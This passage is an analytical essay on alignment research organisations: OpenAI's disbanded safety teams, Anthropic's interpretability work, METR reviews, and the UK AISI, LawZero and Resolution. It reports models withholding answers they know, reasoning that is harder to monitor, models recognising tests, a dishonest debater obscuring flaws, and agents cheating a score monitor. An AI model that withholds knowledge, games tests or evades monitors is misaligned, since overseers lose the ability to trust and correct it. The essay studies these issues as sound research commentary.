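The team also awarded grants from a $10 million fund for outside researchers. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that Conjecture had tried on a small scale, to find 16 million features in GPT-4, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognizable concepts. The paper on this work came out in June 2024, after the team had closed.

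### The promise of computing power

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, ten months into the team's four-year project. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was integrating the team's members more closely with the rest of its research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do on safety.

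Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received anything close to the promised amount and instead drew on an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter. One of them said nobody had specified whether the 20% meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1 or 2% at first and most of it in the last year.

OpenAI had therefore not clearly broken its promise by May 2024, because on the last reading most of the computing power was not yet due. It had also promised the power to the whole effort and expected other teams to contribute, so it might have counted their alignment work too. But the promise was too vague to protect the researchers when they needed it. If OpenAI had published a yearly amount, everyone could have seen whether it was providing the promised computing power.

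The promise would also have shrunk in relative terms, because it was a share of what OpenAI had in July 2023. Suppose that the company's computing power doubled every year, so that it had eight times as much in the fourth year as in the first (again an invented figure). The team's share of the total in that fourth year would have been

20% / 8 = 2.5%

on the most generous reading, and about 0.6% if the promise meant 5% a year.

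The team's end may have had more to do with Sutskever's relationship with Altman than with computing power. Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, was on OpenAI's board in November 2023 and voted to dismiss Altman, who returned within days. After that, Sutskever had little influence with Altman, who controlled the team's resources. Perutz's laboratory depended similarly on Harold Himsworth, but Himsworth supported it for two decades.

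Leike soon began leading similar research at Anthropic, so some of the knowledge OpenAI lost went to a competitor. The people who left Bell Labs also took their knowledge with them. When a company closes a team, the world therefore loses less than the company does, as long as the team's members find another employer that will let them continue their work.

### The Mission Alignment team

OpenAI set up its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026. The company moved the team's six or seven members to other jobs, and their leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist. OpenAI described this as a routine reorganization for a fast-moving company.

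That explanation is believable for such a small group. The team's main job was to help employees and the public understand OpenAI's mission, and the company had other people working on technical alignment, so disbanding the team is weaker evidence of neglect than disbanding Superalignment. But in October 2024 OpenAI had also dissolved a team that advised on its readiness for very advanced AI. If reorganizations are this routine, a researcher there can't count on any team lasting through a ten-year project.

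### Anthropic's interpretability team

Anthropic has had an interpretability team since its founding. Chris Olah, a co-founder, had led similar research at OpenAI. In 2021 the team studied networks with only one or two layers, and by May 2024 it had found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that customers were using. Anthropic's *Research* lists 35 posts by the team, compared with 50 on alignment.

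The team originally aimed to explain networks completely. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, compare this to reading a computer program. This is difficult because a network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts overlap. Unrelated concepts can then appear strongly connected, and researchers have to work out which connections matter. In August 2026 Turner and colleagues were still investigating this problem in a one-layer model, which suggests that a full account of Claude was far off.

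Researchers have had more success explaining one behaviour at a time. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when a user hints at a harmful purpose. The model correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

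The model could have been reasoning its way to a wrong answer or failing to use information it had. Goel and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model draws on. Normally, parts of the model attend to the correct option and pass it on. When features that detect harm interacted with a feature connected with refusing requests, the model attended less to the correct option. Turning down the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%.

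This is good evidence that the feature causes the wrong answers, although turning down refusal might also make a model more helpful in other ways. Goel and colleagues asked readers to treat the work like early results shared at a lab meeting. The work is useful for safety because the model's output never indicates that it is withholding the answer, so someone who read only the output might conclude that the model didn't have it.

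### The turn to work that pays off within 18 months

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team now concentrated on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The change had taken about a year. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the need for partial answers had become urgent.

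Many monitoring methods rely on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic also needed to find out what its models had been "thinking" during incidents such as the break-ins.

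The team's newer tools turn a model's internal activity into words. One, the Jacobian lens, shows which concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. It measures how small changes in that activity would affect the model's output, averaged over many pieces of text. Some of these measurements are mostly noise, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted them into groups and gave the poor ones little weight. The new version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

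Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Lewis Smith and seven colleagues, describes the team's move from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems on which it can measure progress. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic, whose researchers wanted to know how Claude would behave if it did not realize it was being tested. Adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity worked better than more complicated methods.

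Two rival companies reached the same conclusion, so a decision by one company's managers can't fully explain it. Odlyzko made the same point about the decline of free research in the 1990s. The teams may have followed the evidence, or both may have felt the same commercial pressure. Nanda's example supports the first explanation, but commercial pressure is hard to rule out, because a company has an obvious use for monitors and much less for a theory that might take 20 years to develop.

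The companies may have given up too soon on the search for a fuller explanation of their models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence that networks tangle unrelated concepts together. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in an older image model were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design. Cammarata calls his argument a working hypothesis, and understanding single neurons is still a long way from understanding a whole model. But he works at Goodfire, a separate company, so the search does not depend on Anthropic. By the deletion test, Anthropic's change of direction does less harm than it would if nobody else were trying.

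Eighteen months would have been far too short for Perutz, but it makes more sense for people who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years, because a complete theory would be of little use if it came after those systems.

### What METR found

Anthropic publishes reports on the risk from its own models. The first was a practice run. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged the risk of misaligned actions leading to a catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a longer argument. It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would be very unlikely to go unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from narrower problems. It admits that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic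 believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

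This is the best outside evidence on what the company's alignment work had achieved by mid-2026, and it is not encouraging. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the absence of a catastrophe can't be credited to the safety teams, and the risk will rise as models improve unless alignment improves too. But METR examined whether Anthropic could show that its models were safe. A method can help a great deal without supporting such a strong claim, so METR's finding does not mean that the teams had achieved nothing.

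The review was also fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the company to be a real check on it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Those ties are a good reason to doubt METR's favourable verdicts, but not to dismiss its criticisms.

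Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, reached a compatible view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), adapted from a document written for colleagues, he thought that most current models were pretty well aligned but was very worried about future ones. The incidents of 2026, which came to light after he wrote this, make his view of current models look somewhat optimistic.

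### How far the teams resemble Bell Labs

Safety teams inside AI companies most resemble Bell Labs in where they find their problems. Bell's scientists learned what needed improving from AT&T's network, and safety researchers learn it from their company's models. But Bell's engineers could tell whether an amplifier worked, while an alignment team often can't tell whether its work has succeeded, because a model may behave well only when it recognizes a test. Cotra points out that it is also hard to know whether training has improved a model or just taught it to do well on the tests. The AI systems that worry alignment researchers most also don't exist yet, unlike Bell's network.

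Funding is much less secure than it was at AT&T, a regulated monopoly with little reason to cut research. Safety researchers need the same chips that their company uses to train and sell its products, so increasing their share visibly leaves fewer for the rest of the business. OpenAI's Superalignment team had to compete for its computing power every quarter.

Competition makes this worse, but the companies argue that it also makes their safety work more important. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a company can raise the standard for the whole industry by building advanced AI responsibly. He thinks this works far better if the company is among the leaders. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei cites decisions that cost Anthropic money, including strong safeguards against biological weapons, a delay in releasing Mythos, and support for state regulation when it was politically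 risky.

Calvin's list has examples on the other side, such as heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic also removed its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable, a change Amodei defended as necessary for flexibility. Other critics object to the safety work itself because it can speed up the race by making AI more useful. Training with human feedback began as alignment research and helped make chatbots commercially successful. If this training brought dangerous systems closer, that also counts against G.

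Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's sacrifices were real. He thinks the company looks good if alignment is difficult but solvable with its current methods, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if alignment is much harder. Competition supports work on the easier version of the problem because customers want models that do as they ask, but customers have far less reason to pay for research on a superintelligent system that does not exist.

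AI companies have shared some of their safety research, but they share much less about how they build their models. Anthropic's discoveries about its own models influenced DeepMind, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their code. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

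Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. MIRI gave a similar reason for its secrecy. The reason may be a good one, but withholding information also protects a company's commercial lead. AT&T shared the transistor partly because the government was suing it, but AI companies share their safety methods voluntarily, so each can stop when sharing hurts its business too much.

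## New alignment institutes, 2023 to 2026

Alignment researchers outside the AI companies now have far more money than MIRI ever did. Governments and philanthropists have funded three different ways of organizing their research. The UK AI Security Institute pays researchers who stay at their own institutions. LawZero, in Montreal, has hired staff to pursue one idea for a safer kind of AI. Resolution, which launched as Sequent in June 2026, aims to pursue several approaches within one large organization.

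| | UK AI Security Institute | LawZero | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 2023 (its grant fund in 2025) | June 2025 | June 2026 |
| Money | £27 million for grants | $30 million at launch, and more since | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions |
| People | 60 funded projects, besides its own alignment team | About 40 staff in July 2026 | 40 to 80 staff planned within two years |
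| Research | Many approaches in many places | One approach | Several approaches in one organization |

### Paying researchers where they are

The UK institute tests AI models for dangerous abilities and advises the government. It also has an alignment team, which Geoffrey Irving advised as the institute's chief scientist. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that the team had bet on field building, or getting more people to work on alignment. It did this mainly through a grant fund, the Alignment Project.

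The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The team shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Economists at Yale and MIT, for example, are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, and whether making a system deliberately forget some things would help. A Stanford group is testing an AI training method whose results should be easier to predict.

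OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that this money does not influence which projects win, and that most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million. It also concedes that AI companies have no special advantage in many useful kinds of alignment research, and that outsiders should prepare in case today's methods stop working.

Like the Howard Hughes institute, the Alignment Project can reach people who would never move. Few of its economists and mathematicians would otherwise have spent much time on alignment, so E in the formula for net contribution is low. They can also bring in their students. But 60 scattered groups will rarely meet by chance, and each has money for only one project, rather than the long, flexible support that worked so well for the Howard Hughes institute's biologists.

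The grants are too recent to judge, but the institute's own team has produced some useful warnings. Irving described one paper in which training a model to behave consistently made its written reasoning harder to follow, and a later paper in which lighter training avoided the problem.

### LawZero's single approach

Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists who made modern AI possible, launched LawZero with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*). That money alone would have run out around the end of 2026. The Gates Foundation added a grant in August 2025 (LawZero, 2025), and the Canadian government later signed a letter of intent to support the institute (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). LawZero had about 40 people in July, and its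 executive director hoped for 100 within a year and eventually more than 300 (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*).

LawZero calls its approach Scientist AI. Bengio wants a system that estimates what is true and has no goals of its own. Today's chatbots, by contrast, learn by imitating what people write, and developers then train them to complete tasks. Scientist AI would keep track of where each statement came from, so that it could learn that somebody believes the earth is flat without accepting that belief as true. One part would propose explanations and another would check them, both in ordinary language.

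Scientist AI could guard against harm from a less trustworthy AI agent by estimating the probability that each action would be harmful and blocking those whose probability was too high. Choosing the limit is difficult because even a low limit can allow many harmful actions. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and an agent takes 50,000 actions that are all just below it, about 50 of them will still do harm. The estimates also have to be right when the agent is smarter than Scientist AI.

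LawZero takes the same kind of risk as Japan's Fifth Generation project by committing to one technique, but it is more flexible about the product. Its managers plan to start with a guard that works with other companies' models and may build a complete model later, so their work could remain useful even if ordinary AI improves. So far LawZero has published papers, including a non-technical overview of Scientist AI, but no tool that others depend on.

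### What Resolution is trying to do

Resolution combines Irving and several colleagues from the UK institute's alignment team with a group from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that studies how neural networks change as they learn. Daniel Murfet, Timaeus's head of research, had given up a tenured post in mathematics to work there.

In its founding post, Resolution argues that AI companies mostly fix problems as they appear, and so can't say when their methods will stop working. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants reasons to expect that the system will behave well. One such reason would be a proof that a training method becomes safe enough given enough time and data. Resolution does not expect to prove this for real neural networks, but hopes to prove it under simpler assumptions and then bring real training closer to them.

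An old experiment shows why Irving thinks theory is necessary. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge an answer they couldn't have worked out alone. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested the idea with human debaters, who argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She fixed several flaws in the rules, but she couldn't stop a dishonest debater from giving an argument so long and tangled that the honest one could not find the mistake in it, even when both suspected there was one.

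Irving says nobody has a good solution to this problem. Today's models lose track of the argument after a few turns of debate, so experiments on them may not show how serious the problem will become. Theorists can study it now without running experiments.

MIRI also chose theory, but it avoided neural networks and kept most of its later work private. Resolution plans to test its theories on real networks and to publish quickly unless a review finds that the work could be misused. That should expose mistakes sooner, but Resolution still faces MIRI's central difficulty, which is that a correct proof about a simplified system may be of little use for understanding a real one.

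A few research directors will each choose the direction, people and culture of one area, and will report to Irving. The first areas include learning theory, methods for supervising very capable AI, and personas, the patterns of character a model learns from human writing. Perutz gave Cambridge's scientists similar freedom. Irving also promises not to move everyone onto one favoured project if time seems short, partly because people would still disagree about how much time was left. Recruits may want that promise in their contracts, given what happened at Janelia.

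Resolution has a grant from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also supported MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The base amount is $108 million, nearly 15 times what MIRI spent in 2020. Another $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the institute needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

### Filling each other's gaps

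Resolution combines these areas mainly because a partial answer in one may complete a partial answer in another. Learning theory might show when in training a model's character is easiest to change, while research on supervision might show what to change it to. Theorists may also prove that honest debate is the best strategy for both sides, but the proof helps only if real training leads models to that strategy. Learning theory could show whether it does.

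Earlier institutes give this argument some support. Developing the metabolic theory at Santa Fe took both a physicist and ecologists, and Hollingsworth found that laboratories that made many discoveries covered a moderate range of fields. Resolution's fields are closer to each other than Santa Fe's, since most of them share a mathematical language. Perimeter offers less support, because nobody has shown that housing rival theorists together changed their work.

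The founders' best example is their own experience. But the two teams began working together while they had different employers, so their experience is better evidence that their ideas were compatible than that the teams had to merge.

Resolution also hopes that one success among several attempts will be enough. Suppose each of six areas has a 10% chance of success (all the figures in this example are invented). If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one success is

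1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47

But the six may share an assumption, for instance that simple mathematical models can tell us something useful about superintelligent systems. Suppose there is a 25% chance that they can, and that each area then has a 40% chance. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to

0.25 × (1 − 0.6⁶) = 0.24

The Alignment Project's economists and physicists probably share fewer assumptions than Resolution's staff will. A funder can spread risk across research areas with grants, so a single organization is justified only if work in one area helps work in the others.

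### Frequent contact

If superintelligence is a few years away, groups that exchange ideas every six months will do so only about six times in three years, compared with about 150 times for groups that meet weekly. Resolution therefore wants talented people to work in the same building and talk regularly.

The evidence supports this for people who work on something together. West met the two ecologists nearly every week, and neighbouring laboratories in Paris were far more likely to start joint projects. But Waldinger found no benefit from good colleagues who only worked nearby. Semi-independent directors could easily end up working near each other without collaborating, because each would have a separate team and no pressing reason to work with the others. Janelia kept its groups small to prevent this, but Resolution has announced no similar rule.

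Resolution has also compromised on having everyone in one building. Most of the work will be in Berkeley, but some researchers will work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. Timaeus itself began as a remote-first organization. People who already know each other may work well at a distance, as the separated laboratories in Paris did, but distance is most likely to hinder the unexpected combinations that Resolution most wants.

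### Shared security and automation

AI companies now withhold some of their best models from general release for long periods. They may refuse to share these models with an institute that can't protect them from theft, and governments may also influence that decision. Good security is expensive even for a small group, so it costs less per person in a large one. The same is true of software that lets AI agents run experiments and check each other's work.

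This is probably Resolution's strongest argument for size. Anyone with money can buy ordinary computing time, just as they can buy the standard laboratory equipment in Baruffaldi and Gaessler's study. Well-tested research software and a company's trust are much harder to buy, so they are more like the instruments from the Cambridge workshops. Resolution hopes to let other nonprofits use its software, which would add to G, the gain to outsiders, but it admits that the security needed for the best models could make this harder.

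### Independence

Resolution's founders could have joined an AI company and had better access to models. They stayed outside partly because, they argue, most company safety research has narrowed to a few experimental approaches and urgent work tends to pull everyone towards it. They also wrote that they "might need to yell" if they found that alignment was harder than companies believed.

Irving later said he had put this badly. He wants to publish obstacles throughout the research and celebrate them as much as successes. Complexity theorists already do this. Some of their best-known results show that families of methods can't settle whether P equals NP, the most famous problem in their field.

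The record of company teams supports both reasons. OpenAI's staff avoided research they did not expect to be allowed to publish, and the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind both shifted to work that would produce results sooner. In *Import AI 461*, Anthropic co-founder Clark welcomed Resolution partly because it would be free to raise the alarm.

Resolution's freedom will have limits. A company that dislikes what it publishes could stop sharing unreleased models with it. Resolution hopes for new donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. If these donations come, the institute will depend on money whose value rises and falls with that of the companies it might have to criticize.

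### What Resolution costs the rest of the field

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, and Interval Research closed when its one backer moved on. The $108 million will not sustain Resolution for long if it grows as planned. Tying part of the other $52 million to hiring gives managers a reason to recruit too quickly, which critics said Conjecture did. Resolution was still looking for a chief operating officer while it was expanding, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Convergent's founders also needed more help with management than expected.

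The greater harm is to other organizations. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the UK institute finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior researchers, so it will struggle to replace those who left. He himself left to move back to the United States with his family, so the institute would have lost him anyway.

Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may make the shortage worse. It does not plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. This may speed up its own work, but in Waldinger's study doctoral students gained the most from a good department.

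A rough calculation with invented productivity figures illustrates how much this could matter. One unit is what an experienced alignment researcher achieves in a year in an existing team. Suppose Resolution hires 60 researchers, the middle of its target range, with 45 from other alignment teams and 15 from fields such as mathematics, where they would have done nothing for alignment. If working at Resolution makes everyone 30% more productive, A is 60 × 1.3 = 78 and E is 45. Beginners fill the 45 vacancies and achieve 0.4 units each, so G is 18.

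If Resolution's basic grant lasts three years, it provides $36 million a year. If all of the Alignment Project's £27 million went to its first 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000, or about $600,000. Resolution's money could therefore pay for 60 grants of that size a year. If each produces half a unit, M is 30.

| What happens | A | E | G | M | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
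| As above | 78 | 45 | 18 | 30 | 21 |
| Researchers are no more productive at Resolution | 60 | 45 | 18 | 30 | 3 |
| All 60 come from alignment teams | 78 | 60 | 24 | 30 | 12 |
| All 60 come from alignment teams and nobody replaces them | 78 | 60 | 0 | 30 | −12 |

With these figures, whether other teams can fill their vacancies matters even more than whether Resolution makes its own staff more productive. Resolution has mostly left the training of replacements to others. It could reduce the damage by recruiting more mathematicians and physicists from outside the field, as Irving hopes to, or by spending its small budget for outside grants on training.

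### Whether AI agents can replace some of the researchers

Resolution expects to spend heavily on AI agents, so 60 people there may do the work of many more. The best evidence for this is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small open models, including deception and flattering agreement with users.

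Five agents worked on each problem. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It posted the result where the other four could see it, then tried again, for up to 48 hours. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result)

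Chen and colleagues scored each problem by taking the geometric mean of its three to five test scores. A method that scored 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 would get 0.4, the cube root of their product, rather than the ordinary average of 0.57. This meant an agent could not do well by fixing only the easy parts.

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the AI agents' best methods improved results on all ten problems. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on larger models. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the best human idea. The human ideas came from 28 experienced researchers, who covered seven of the problems and had up to eight hours each. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

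An agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the computers used to train the models. A researcher paid $150 an hour could cost $1,200 for a single idea. But the researchers had no chance to test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

The methods may also have done more damage than the headline result suggests. The models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the check for side effects could not reliably detect losses smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance.

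When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from seeing each other's results, the improvement on one problem fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, although they tried this only once. Agents may benefit from sharing what they learn, as people do. The agents also tended to use whatever method the literature favoured. On flattery, 98% of the attempts used the same basic approach. An institute that wants many different ideas can't rely on agents to supply them unprompted.

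### Choosing what to work on

All of this worked because the agents could check their success against a benchmark. Much alignment research has no such test, so somebody has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AI models make this judgment. Experienced safety researchers scored research proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers had scored confidently and at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

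The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on about 55 pairs, or 60%, compared with the 46 expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about ten points, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

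The test measures agreement between experts, who could all be wrong about which proposal would work. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had little chance to think or look anything up. Still, the weak results of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that a model can lead on general tests without judging research well.

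Models do much better once somebody has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems and compared how much computing each needed to reach the same result. The best model needed less than half as much as the best expert and cost about a thirtieth as much to run. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar pattern in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

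Under Resolution's plan, its directors would choose the questions and definitions, and AI agents would prove theorems and run experiments. Computers can check proofs, and AI systems are quickly solving hard open problems in mathematics, so theory may be easier to automate than people assume. But there is no comparable way to check whether a definition captures what people mean by a safe system.

Agents can produce plausible work faster than people can judge it. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that this could convince researchers that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes how this begins in practice at the research organization Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred sets of changes in dense jargon, and researchers who read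 through them often came away with the wrong impression. At two hours per method, checking all 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study would take one person 80 working weeks.

Agents will therefore probably reduce the number of people needed to run experiments and work out proofs, but make people with the experience to judge that work more valuable. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, which would be too soon for most of today's beginners to gain that experience. He accepts that it could take ten years, in which case an institute that trains few beginners would eventually run short of people who can judge its agents' work.
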